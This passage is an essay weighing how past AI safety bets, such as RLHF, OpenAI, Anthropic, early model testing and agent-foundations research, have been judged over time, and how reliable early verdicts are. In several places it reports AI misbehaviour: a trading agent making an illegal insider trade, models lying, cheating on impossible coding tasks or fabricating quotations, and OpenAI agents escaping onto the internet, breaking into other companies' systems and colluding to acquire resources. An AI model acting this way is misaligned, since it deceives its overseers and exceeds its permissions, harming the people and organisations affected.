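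The end of 2030 would be a fair deadline for a first successful prediction of this kind. That would allow about four years to test Ngo's version of the bet on systems it is meant to explain, and leave a little time before 2032 to use what researchers had learned. If no prediction had succeeded by then, logical induction could still be good mathematics, but its defenders could no longer say both that it needs decades and that it is a way to make the first powerful AI safe.

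## Why the verdicts changed and how long each bet needed

So far, new evidence about the effects of the five bets explains only some of the changes in opinion about them. Setting a 2030 deadline for judging agent foundations, however, assumes that new evidence will decide the verdict.

| Bet | First verdict | Verdicts in 2026 | What moved them | Settled | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2020: Shah praises the summarisation paper | Ngo: the methods it was meant to lead to never came. Marks: it was the right place to start | ChatGPT; a weaker overhang argument | It works on language models, companies adopted it, and ChatGPT sped up AI | RLHF's share of the speedup; whether human feedback can control AI beyond human level |
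| OpenAI and the 2017 grant | 2015: Alexander fears that open designs will help careless developers. 2017: Open Philanthropy expects its partnership to do good | Ngo: the field trusted Altman for too long | ChatGPT; Altman's return after his dismissal | OpenAI became very important, and its board could not remove its chief executive | What Google would have done without a rival; what Karnofsky changed as a director |
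| Anthropic | 2021: friendly press and investors, with some private doubts | Ngo: Amodei helped create the race he now wants to win. Marks: its leaders listen to good arguments | Frontier releases from 2024; a weaker safety pledge in 2026 | It competes at the frontier | Whether alignment is further along, at each level of ability, than it would have been |
| Early tests | 2023: Hubinger and Campos disagree about the promises attached to them | Gyges: METR cannot restrain Anthropic. Amodei: testers should have ongoing access | Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to stop | Outsiders can test models, and governments want them to | Whether tests would catch a catastrophic ability, and whether a government would act |
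| MIRI's research on agents | 2016: reviewers are mostly unimpressed | Ngo: it is going well. An early contributor: it has little to do with today's AI | One enthusiastic review; MIRI's own loss of hope; the success of language models | It produced real mathematics and no dangerous AI | Whether the theory can predict anything about real systems |

### What moved the verdicts

Some people changed their verdicts because they learned more about a bet's effects. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he saw the user figures. Christiano conceded that his forecast for debate had been wrong. Critics of the 2017 grant got their best evidence when Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023.

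Marks lost faith in the overhang argument because of the prospect of an explosion in AI software, not because he had learned anything new about RLHF. This was mainly a change in his view of the counterfactual, but such changes are hard to separate from new facts about the bet's effects. The investment boom also weakened the overhang argument, and ChatGPT helped cause the boom, so learning about one of the bet's effects also changed people's view of what would have happened without it.

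Ngo's verdict on RLHF is harsher than most earlier ones largely because he uses a different standard. In *What just happened?* he mainly judges how honestly people reasoned, not what their work did. For example, he complains that the first version of Christiano's defence didn't mention ChatGPT. In the discussion he proposed that the field should treat appeals to counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate as rationalisation by default, except from people who had shown enough integrity that others could trust them to expose an employer's bad behaviour. One commenter preferred to let people do their best with such reasoning, since such a strict rule would exclude too many plausible ways of doing good.

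People can judge someone's reasoning early, because emails and published arguments exist long before the effects do. That can't replace a verdict on results, though, since someone can reason honestly and still do harm, or deceive themselves and get lucky. Defenders can also change the standard. Tom accused Anthropic's defenders of this when they began to stress the value of having careful people in power.

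In other cases, such as Shah's and Habryka's remarks on RLHF, the verdict may have changed only because different people were giving it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more money in 2017 after hearing from one new reviewer. The first public verdicts on Anthropic came from journalists and investors, while some recent ones come from people who have worked there. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and said that "neither company is acting responsibly", as Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Coxon presumably thought better of Anthropic when he joined, so he may really have changed his mind, but it is hard to say why without an earlier statement to compare.

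MIRI's loss of hope in agent foundations is the hardest change to explain, because any of three causes could have been enough. Its leaders cited the shortage of time, but the research had also produced little that anyone could use, and they may have come to see the problem as harder.

### When the whole problem looks easier

For most of the 2010s, many people in the field thought they might have to align the first very powerful AI on the first try. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes researchers who no longer expect this. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organizations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The next month David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction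 from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

They had two main reasons. First, language models absorb a good deal about human values from the text they train on. Nobody knew how to teach those values to the kind of AI that led the field in the 2010s, such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. Second, progress has been gradual enough for developers to correct one model's mistakes in the next.

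In *Alignment will happen by default*, Garriga-Alonso cited as evidence an experiment in which an AI trading agent under pressure from its managers used a secret tip about a merger to make an illegal trade. The agent almost never did this when researchers added instructions that strongly discouraged it, and almost always did when the instructions strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concluded that the model had been trying to do what it thought its managers wanted. He also cited a study in which researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25 percent to 5 percent.

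Commenters gave less reassuring examples. One asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long scanned document, and it made them up. Garriga-Alonso tried the same document, got a quotation that the model had not taken from it, and called this "a bit of an update" against his view. Another cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 percent of the time, even when the prompt asked it to report that a task was impossible.

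Dalrymple's evidence is harder to examine. His estimate fell from the seventies in 2022 to under 5 percent by mid-2026, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with an introduction written by an AI model. He had questioned each new model to see whether it was becoming wise, and began to get answers he liked from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. He says he "can't even transfer the evidence", and warns people not to change their minds just because he sounds convinced.

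To justify a fall from 45 percent to 6.5, the midpoints of Dalrymple's two ranges, the evidence would have to be about 12 times as likely in a world where AI turns out safe as in one where it causes extinction. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, an essay from early 2026, gives a sceptic's reason to doubt that models' pleasant behaviour is such strong evidence. The sceptic fears what will happen once models have had much more training on long tasks and also reflect on their own goals, and today's models could behave well whether or not that fear is right. If their good behaviour is only twice as likely in the safe world, 45 percent should fall to about 29.

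Several researchers who are pleased with current models share this doubt. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt said that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would break once models were far more capable than people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought safe AI was possible only with regulation, because companies would need to make their systems "millions of times safer".

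Hubinger's statements in 2025 and 2026 are consistent, though they can look like a change of mind. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he called most current models "pretty well aligned", but he also wrote that year that he remained very worried about future models. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

Other people were becoming more pessimistic. *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes its writer's loss of confidence in the plan the field was following in 2024, though it answers the title question with a no. Then, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes large groups of agents that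 worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes even a prominent OpenAI researcher as "spooked". Dalrymple gave his figure of under 5 percent before OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, so it doesn't take them into account.

### How one change rescores every bet

Whether past safety work was useful depends heavily on what kind of problem alignment is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares the effort spent on several difficult projects, using rough estimates from chatbots. By these estimates, people have put about 10,000 person-years into AI safety. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000, and the Apollo programme, including the rocketry that led up to it, took about 3.5 million. The essay's guess that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years,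 and it concludes that the field probably won't finish in time.

In this picture, safety comes from many layers of patient work. The essay contrasts it with the view that alignment resembles P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. On that view, alignment needs a theoretical breakthrough that very few researchers are looking for. If that is right, most of those 10,000 person-years may have been wasted.

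A change of view about whether alignment needs a breakthrough can reverse the ranking of two lines of work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that RLHF lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if patient engineering is enough, but raises it by 1 point if alignment needs a breakthrough, because RLHF uses up time. Suppose also that agent foundations does nothing if engineering is enough, but lowers the chance by 0.5 points if alignment needs a breakthrough.

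| Chance that engineering is enough | RLHF | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0.1 points of harm | 0.35 points of benefit |
| 70 percent | 1.1 points of benefit | 0.15 points of benefit |

Somebody who moves from 30 percent to 70 percent should therefore switch from preferring agent foundations to preferring RLHF, even without learning anything new about either. The same change improves the verdict on Anthropic, whose founders wanted to learn from each model before building the next, and on the early tests, which are most useful if warnings come before disasters. It also makes OpenAI's part in the race look less harmful, because lost time matters less if the remaining work is straightforward.

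But optimism about AI does not raise every score. If the risk is only 6 percent without further alignment research, that research can't lower it by more than 6 percentage points. And if models are safer mainly because human writing taught them human values, safety researchers were partly lucky. So a person could reasonably be both less worried about AI than in 2020 and less impressed by the past decade of safety work.

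### How long each kind of claim takes

The evaluation horizon depends mostly on how many other people have to act before there is anything to observe.

| Claim | Time from the start of the bet |
|---|---|
| The method works | Less than a year for outside testing of GPT-4; two to three years for RLHF on language models; about three for logical induction, as mathematics |
| People adopt it | One to two years for company testing policies; more than five for RLHF in ChatGPT and about six for most rivals; no adoption yet for agent foundations after 13 |
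| It accelerated AI | About seven years for the founding of OpenAI; the size of RLHF's contribution is still open after nine |
| An institution kept its purpose | Under three years for Anthropic's promise to stop; almost eight for the OpenAI board's control |
| Catastrophe became less likely | No answer yet for any of the five |

Researchers can often find out for themselves whether a method works, using a computer and careful comparisons. They still have to say what it works for. Logical induction, for example, met its mathematical goal by 2016, but nobody has shown that it helps with a real AI system.

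Adoption depends on what a method requires of its adopters and what they gain. A company could write a testing policy in months, and governments were asking for one. RLHF required a good enough language model, paid human judges and a product worth selling, so five years was not especially slow. A funder who judged both bets after three years would have counted testing as a success and RLHF as a failure.

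There is no set time after which a claim about an institution can be judged, because an institution can easily keep to its purpose until that purpose conflicts with its other interests. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company on paper from 2019, but that control faced its first serious test when the directors dismissed Altman. Anthropic's promise to stop also required little sacrifice at first. An institution can fail a test on a particular day, but passing one shows only that it withstood that much pressure. Anthropic's refusal to change its terms for the Defense Department, for example, does not show what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

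### Why waiting can make a claim harder to score

Waiting longer improves verdicts on questions such as whether companies will adopt a method, but it often doesn't help to show what would have happened without the bet, because each later event depends partly on the bet and partly on other things.

Suppose ChatGPT brought powerful AI four weeks closer, and each later year adds an independent error, typically two weeks, to any estimate of when powerful AI would otherwise have come. The squares of independent errors add, so the typical total error after n years is 2 × √n weeks. After one year it is two weeks, half the size of the effect. After four years it is four weeks, the same size as the effect, and after nine years it is six weeks, which is larger than the effect.

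The effect may also grow, if an early start attracts investment that leads to further investment. But larger investment has more possible causes, so this growth does not necessarily make the early start's contribution easier to identify. Later events can even remove the comparison, as ChatGPT's success did for the question of whether other companies would have developed RLHF on their own. Hardly anyone saw a reason to ask those companies about their plans before November 2022, which was the best time to do so.

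Evidence about what people intended can improve over time. Musk's lawsuit, for example, made public Brockman's journal and the emails of OpenAI's founders. Someone assessing the founders in 2026 therefore knows more about why they acted than someone in 2018 did, but may find it harder to work out what Google would have done if they hadn't.

As part of the answer, a funder could record at the start which other organizations might do the same work, how soon, and what evidence would show that they were about to. This would stop people from choosing whichever alternative suits them after the results come in, though the original guess could still be wrong.

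### Restraint leaves little to see

Jan Kulveit belongs to a research group in Prague that studies systems of many interacting agents. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, he recalled that at a retreat in early 2023 the group talked about several ways to make language models more capable. These included giving models space to work things out, much as people use pen and paper, and building better software around them. The group thought these ideas would speed up AI, so it published nothing about them and went back to theory.

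Kulveit wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thought that if the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money until its funding improved in 2026.

Marks, who did choose to work at an AI company, made the same point, although it counts against his own side. He thinks retrospective assessments are "systematically biased towards doing stuff" because the effects of doing something are easier to observe than the effects of not doing it. The bias is worse for actions that bring power, because power gives people more opportunities to do other visible things.

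This affects who gets a reputation for integrity. Kulveit's example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left over his concerns and warned the public about the company. People noticed partly because he had worked there. Someone who foresaw the same problems and never joined would have had no inside story to tell. Another commenter pointed out that outsiders usually can't tell whether someone turned down a job at an AI company or could not have got it.

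Even people who keep a technique quiet may not know whether doing so helped. Ngo praises a researcher known as Janus for knowing about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became common, and for not publicizing it widely. In this technique, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Another person, who had pushed hard for the open research group EleutherAI to keep the technique quiet, replied that it was unclear whether this had made any difference, and was unsure about making the same choice again.

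One commenter suggested that researchers could publish a cryptographic hash of a dangerous idea, a short code that would later prove they had written it down, and reveal the idea once somebody else had published it. Another had considered this, but thought that showing an idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which are hard to justify for work a researcher has decided not to do. A third thought a hash would prove rather little, because having an idea is a small part of the difficulty of making it work.

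The bias can also count against people who act. In his history, Ngo blames researchers whose projects he can name, while people who stayed out of the field get neither blame nor credit. But a funder looking for successful people to support will mostly find those who built something. Restraint usually becomes visible only when someone else takes the step, and by then it may have delayed that step only briefly. Anthropic gets credit for holding back its chatbot in 2022 largely because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT soon showed how much such a product was worth.

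## How well early scores predict later ones

Nobody scored the five bets at the start and again years later on the same scale. A few people have tried something similar for smaller pieces of safety work, and much better records exist in machine learning, the wider sciences and medicine. These records give a rough idea of how reliable early opinions are and how late opinions go wrong.

### Small grants after two years

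The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants, many of them to individuals, to reduce the risk of human extinction and similar disasters. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed two rounds of grants from when Habryka helped run the fund. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched the web and two forums for each of them and judged whether their results matched what one might have expected. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

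| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with unknown outcomes also did, the figure would be 74 percent. Those six received more than a third of the money, so how they are counted matters a good deal. Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure, but when he followed up on some of the silent grantees, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

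Even the grants that clearly succeeded had mostly succeeded only at an early step. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors or change society more broadly, which he could not measure.

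We can't judge from the review how well the fund's managers predicted these results, because they had not published a numerical forecast for each grant. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the managers chose that round's grants through a mixture of independent voting and discussion. If anyone kept the votes, a reviewer could check whether the managers' favourites did better than the grants that barely passed. Experience was the closest thing to a predictor that Sempere found. People who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better.

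### What readers think a year later

LessWrong has a more systematic record. Readers vote on posts as they appear, and a post's total is called its karma. Each winter, in a review of posts that are one to two years old, readers nominate posts, write about them and vote again. The aim, according to *LessWrong Review*, is to see which posts still provide value after the "initial hype fades".

Commenters on *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results* compared the two sets of votes for the first review, which covered posts from 2018, and found a correlation of 0.355. This means that about 13 percent of the variation in one set goes with variation in the other (the square of the correlation). One post had received a very low score mainly because voters disliked its author. Without that post, the correlation was 0.425 and the share was 18 percent.

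The true figure could be higher or lower. The comparison covers only nominated posts, most of which somebody already thought good, and differences are harder to predict within a group that has passed a filter. On the other hand, people tend to vote for posts they have read, and they are more likely to have read those with high karma. The review votes were also noisy. Each post had only about 10 to 20 voters, and one person used 465 of their 500 points against a single post. One participant in the discussion worried that the voting had ranked posts by prestige more than by truth or usefulness.

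Later figures show that few popular posts are eventually chosen as among the best of their year. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* counts 4,826 posts from that year, of which readers chose 50 as the best. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars for 86 Cents* counts 364 posts from the same year with at least 100 karma. If all 50 winners came from that group, about 14 percent of popular posts were chosen, compared with 1 percent of all posts. High karma is therefore a useful sign that a post will be chosen, but at least six out of seven popular posts were not.

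In that second piece, the writer bet against popular posts he thought had no chance, such as fundraising appeals, April Fools' jokes and the announcement of a death. People had good reasons to vote for these when they appeared, but hardly anyone would want to reread them. The reason a post was popular can therefore be a better guide to its later score than the early score itself.

The Effective Altruism Forum once held a similar review of a decade of posts. In *Karma Police*, Nathan Young compared its results with a karma ranking adjusted for the forum's growth and found a correlation of 0.47. This figure is rough because more than half of the review's entries were missing from his list of the top 371 posts by karma, and he gave each of them an arbitrary rank of 1,000.

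All these comparisons are between one popularity vote and another. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* instead compared karma with estimates of what posts had achieved, and found a correlation of about 0.4. But it covered only eight posts, and eight unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that strong about 30 percent of the time.

### Critch's ratings of research areas

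Forecasts that give a date are easier to check than votes. In November 2020, Critch scored ten areas of research out of 10 in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). The scores covered how much new work in each area would help to prevent an existential catastrophe, and how neglected the area had been in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. Critch, who had worked on AI risk for years, called the scores entirely subjective and made them with "essentially zero deference" to other researchers.

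| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
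| Robustness to unfamiliar situations | 1 | 3 | 1 |

He expected every area to become less neglected, which was a safe guess in a growing field. His forecast that interpretability would change much more than agent foundations was riskier. It can be checked against *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of whether safety research deals with racism, which used AI models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year. Silva's percentages imply that interpretability papers rose from 19 to about 417, while agent foundations papers went from 6 to about 8. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so agent foundations' share of all papers fell.

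Critch was right about this contrast, at least by paper count. But he defined neglect as too little technical progress compared with what the world needs, and explicitly not as a lack of "buzz". Hundreds of interpretability papers could still leave the important problems unsolved. Agent foundations researchers also publish much of their work online rather than at conferences, so Silva's count probably misses some of it.

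The evidence on fairness roughly fits his forecast of slow change. *Whose fairness?* (2026) collects 692 papers on bias, including 53 from 2021, 145 from 2023 and 156 from 2025. Most of the growth came before 2024. In Silva's larger collection, research on AI ethics as a whole stayed between 5 and 7 percent of accepted papers.

Two years before ChatGPT, Critch gave preference learning, the area that includes RLHF, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. He expected companies to use it mainly to make products that people want to use. He wrote that progress on alignment in general would bring powerful AI into use sooner and leave less time for international treaties. In the discussion, he similarly said that progress on robustness "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time".

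Habryka criticized RLHF in much the same way in 2023 and recalled having done so earlier. Critch's version is better evidence that people could foresee the problem, because anyone can read what he wrote in 2020. He predicted that preference learning and alignment would "take off" in the 2020s and 2030s, though he did not predict a chatbot with 100 million users.

Six years of events have tested Critch's forecasts of where researchers would go, but his score for how helpful their work would be is as disputed as it was in 2020. Christiano replied that year that if developers can better control what an AI system is trying to do, the system is less likely to do something nobody wants. Sam Marks's 2026 defence of RLHF rests on the same idea.

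When LessWrong readers reviewed Critch's post about a year after it appeared, two praised it for setting out an unusual view of the problem, though one did not share that view and the other was unsure. Neither checked a forecast, and it was probably too early to do so. A good score in a review like this can mean that readers found the writing useful to think with, whether or not it was correct.

Rising research topics are hard to spot from publication counts alone. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) searched 80,814 conference papers for early signs that a topic would surge. They set their criteria using data from 2017 to 2021, then tested them on surges from 2023 to 2025. Their method flagged 63 percent of the topics that surged, but only 27 percent of the topics it flagged went on to surge, compared with 13.5 percent of all topics.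 At those rates, 27 of 200 topics would surge, and the method would flag 17 of them along with 46 that would not.

### Reviewers' scores and later citations

In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, tested how consistently experts judge papers by sending a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. Committees that decided at random would have agreed on about a quarter of those papers, so the reviewers did better than chance but not by much. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021 and again found that about half of the accepted papers would change if a new committee reviewed the submissions.

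Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers after seven years. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

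That conclusion needs some care because accepted papers all had fairly high scores. Height may be a poor predictor of who plays best among professional basketball players, even though it strongly affects who becomes a professional. Likewise, a fund for safety work may be right to reject most applicants and still have little idea which accepted projects will matter most.

The reviewers also scored each paper separately for potential impact. Those scores had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, so asking about impact directly helped only slightly. The best predictor was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers also attract citations. If that is right, a confident verdict may partly reflect how well the work is explained. This would hurt MIRI,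 whose papers were hard for outsiders to follow, more than OpenAI, whose summaries any contractor could judge.

Comparing scores from different fields is harder still. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) looks at what happened to papers with the same scores in different areas, and concludes that the scores can't be compared. A funder choosing between a project rated by a mathematician and one rated by an engineer has the same difficulty, usually with far fewer ratings.

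### Early citations and late recognition

Early citations predict later ones much better than reviewers do. In *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013), Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási fitted a curve to each paper's first years of citations. The curve depends on how appealing the paper is to other researchers, how soon it gets noticed and how quickly interest fades. A paper's eventual total depends only on its appeal, λ:

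eventual citations = 30 × (e^λ − 1)

A paper with a λ of 1 ends up with about 52 citations, and one with a λ of 2 with about 192. The three researchers used five years of data on physics papers that had already attracted some attention to predict a range for each paper's citations 25 years later. About 94 percent of the papers fell within the predicted range.

However, a range can be right just because it is wide. Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks tried the method in 2014 and found enormous errors for some papers. They reported that it did worse than using a paper's early citations to predict its later ones. The original team answered that a standard correction removes the errors and makes their model more accurate. Both sides relied on early citations, and neither doubted that these are very informative about later ones.

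Early scores predict later ones partly because both measure the same thing, and partly because early success leads to more success. Researchers find papers through other papers that cite them, and the adoption of a safety method can work the same way. Once ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, it was reasonable to guess that more companies would use it. That would have been much harder to guess in 2020, when the method had no users to count.

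Some papers go unnoticed for decades. Qing Ke and colleagues searched more than 22 million papers for these cases in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015). To score a paper, they draw a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they divide the shortfall below the line by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, and then add up the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily along the line scores 0. A paper with no citations for 49 years and 100 in its fiftieth year scores 2,450.

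A 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on a puzzle in quantum mechanics was among the highest scorers. Its citations rose sharply in the 1990s. Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between such papers and ordinary ones, so late recognition is a matter of degree and less exceptional than people had thought.

This gives some support to those who say that deep work, such as MIRI's, can need decades. But Ke and colleagues started with papers that people eventually noticed and looked back at how long it took. Judging a paper that is still neglected requires knowing what share of neglected papers are ever noticed, and the famous examples don't show this. If the share is one in a thousand, decades of neglect are still a bad sign.

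### When later evidence corrects an early result

Medicine can check an early verdict against firmer evidence than citations, because doctors can count how many patients died or fell ill. Researchers sometimes stop a trial early because the new treatment looks so good that withholding it seems wrong. In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010), Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 such trials with 424 trials of the same treatments that had not stopped early.

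The trials that stopped early showed much larger benefits than the other trials. On average, their relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was 0.71 times that of the other trials. For example, if the other trials found that a treatment cut the risk of death by 20 percent, the trials that stopped early would typically show a cut of about 43 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.71). The gap was widest in small trials.

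Chance explains much of the gap. A trial's results fluctuate as data from more patients come in, and a rule that stops the trial when the results look excellent will tend to stop it when chance has pushed them up. The comparison may overstate the problem, because the trials that ran to the end include those that had bad luck early on, but stopping early clearly tends to exaggerate a treatment's benefit. Anyone who gave a final verdict on Open Philanthropy's grant just after OpenAI promised computing power for alignment would have made a similar mistake.

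Citation counts also favor exaggerated results, because striking results attract citations and a result is more likely to be striking if luck has exaggerated it. In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005), John Ioannidis followed up 45 highly cited studies that had each claimed a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven, found weaker effects for another seven, and confirmed 20. Nobody had properly tested the remaining 11.

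Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six original studies that had not assigned patients to treatments at random, compared with nine of the 39 that had. Six is a very small sample, but the contrast is worrying for AI safety, where nobody assigns companies or grants at random. Most verdicts on the five bets rest on even less evidence than those six studies had.

### How knowing the outcome distorts a judgment

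These comparisons treat the later score as the better one. Later judges have more evidence, but they also know how things turned out, which changes how they remember and evaluate what came before.

Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) that people judge an outcome to have been more likely once they are told it happened. He gave people a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34 percent on average. Others, who read the same account with an added sentence saying the British had won, gave it about 57 percent. Fischhoff told further groups that one of the other outcomes had happened, and they also rated the outcome they were told about as more likely. Asking people to answer as they would have without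 knowing the result did not eliminate the effect.

In another experiment, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. After the visits, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. When people believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they had.

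This is a reason to be cautious when people say in 2026 that the effects of RLHF were obvious in 2020, or that Altman was bound to win his fight with the board in 2023. It is also a reason to value ratings like Critch's, which were published in 2020 and, unlike memories, have not changed since.

Hindsight makes an outcome look more predictable than it was. A related fault is judging a decision by its outcome even when the odds are known. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. They were told that the operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that 8 percent of patients died from it. People rated the decision more highly when told that the man lived than when told that he died.

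The doctor had the same information in both versions, and on average the operation was worthwhile. Allowing for the risk, the man's life expectancy was 68.8 years with the operation (0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55) and 65 without it. Most people in the experiments agreed that the outcome should not affect their rating. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger group in 2023 and found the same bias, even among people who said outcomes should not count.

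An outcome can be a reasonable guide to how good a decision was when nobody knew the true odds, as with a bet on AI safety. Baron and Hershey told people the true odds, so the patient's death gave them no new information about the decision. But when OpenAI's board failed to remove the company's chief executive, people learned that the board's control had probably been weak all along. That should lower one's opinion of the plan to influence OpenAI through its board, though by less than it seems in hindsight.

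### What carries over to AI safety

Some of these results should hold for safety work because they depend on how people judge rather than on what they are judging. Experts who assess the same project separately will often disagree. They will probably find it easier to spot weak projects than to rank strong ones, and spectacular early results will usually turn out to be smaller than they first appeared. There is no reason to think people who study AI risk are free of hindsight or outcome bias, and several have careers and reputations that depend on how the work is judged.

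The correlations carry over less well, since most of them concern attention, such as citations. A paper can collect thousands of citations because it makes AI more dangerous. Anthropic's critics would put the scaling research behind GPT-3 in this group. Reviewers who could predict citations perfectly would know which safety papers would change the field, but they might not know whether the change would be good. Nobody has measured whether reviewers predict benefit better or worse than they predict citations.

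Medicine measures benefit using control groups. Early and later trials both compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, so a later trial can show that an early one was wrong. AI safety bets have no such comparison, so later verdicts on them are not always closer to the truth.

There are also only five cases. A researcher needs about 85 to be fairly sure of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and with five, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be chance. The five bets aren't independent either, because some of the same people took part in several of them. If ChatGPT turns out to have been a disaster, the scores of several bets will fall together, and a judge who praised all of them will look wrong several times because of one event.

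Small grants are a better source of data, since funders have made hundreds of them and most have little effect on one another. A fund could record each manager's score before the decision and have someone who has not seen the scores rate the results after two years and again after six. It should also follow some of the applicants it narrowly rejected. That would show whether the managers can pick people who go on to do good work. It would reveal much less about whether they could have foreseen the effects of founding OpenAI, which depended heavily on how Google, Microsoft and millions of customers responded.

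## How far to discount an early verdict

Until somebody collects such records, readers of an early verdict have to guess how noisy it is. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much the discount should depend on that guess.

Suppose the true values of safety bets follow a bell curve centred on 0. A bet at 0 made no difference, a bet above 0 helped, and a bet below 0 did harm. The standard deviation of the true values, which measures how widely they spread, is t. An early verdict equals the bet's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of s. To get the best estimate of the true value, a reader should multiply the verdict by a weight:

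w = t² / (t² + s²)

Statisticians call this kind of discounting *shrinkage*, because it moves a noisy estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand. The discount grows with the size of the errors relative to the real differences between bets, from almost nothing when the errors are much smaller to nearly total when they are much larger.

Let t be 1, and suppose a critic scores a bet at −1.

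| | Noisy judge (s = 2) | Careful judge (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the verdict | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Best estimate after a verdict of −1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Chance that the bet was good after all | 41 percent | 4 percent |
| Share of all the judge's verdicts with the wrong sign | 35 percent | 15 percent |

The last row comes from the formula arccos(√w) / π. It covers all the judge's verdicts, including those near 0, which can easily fall on the wrong side of it.

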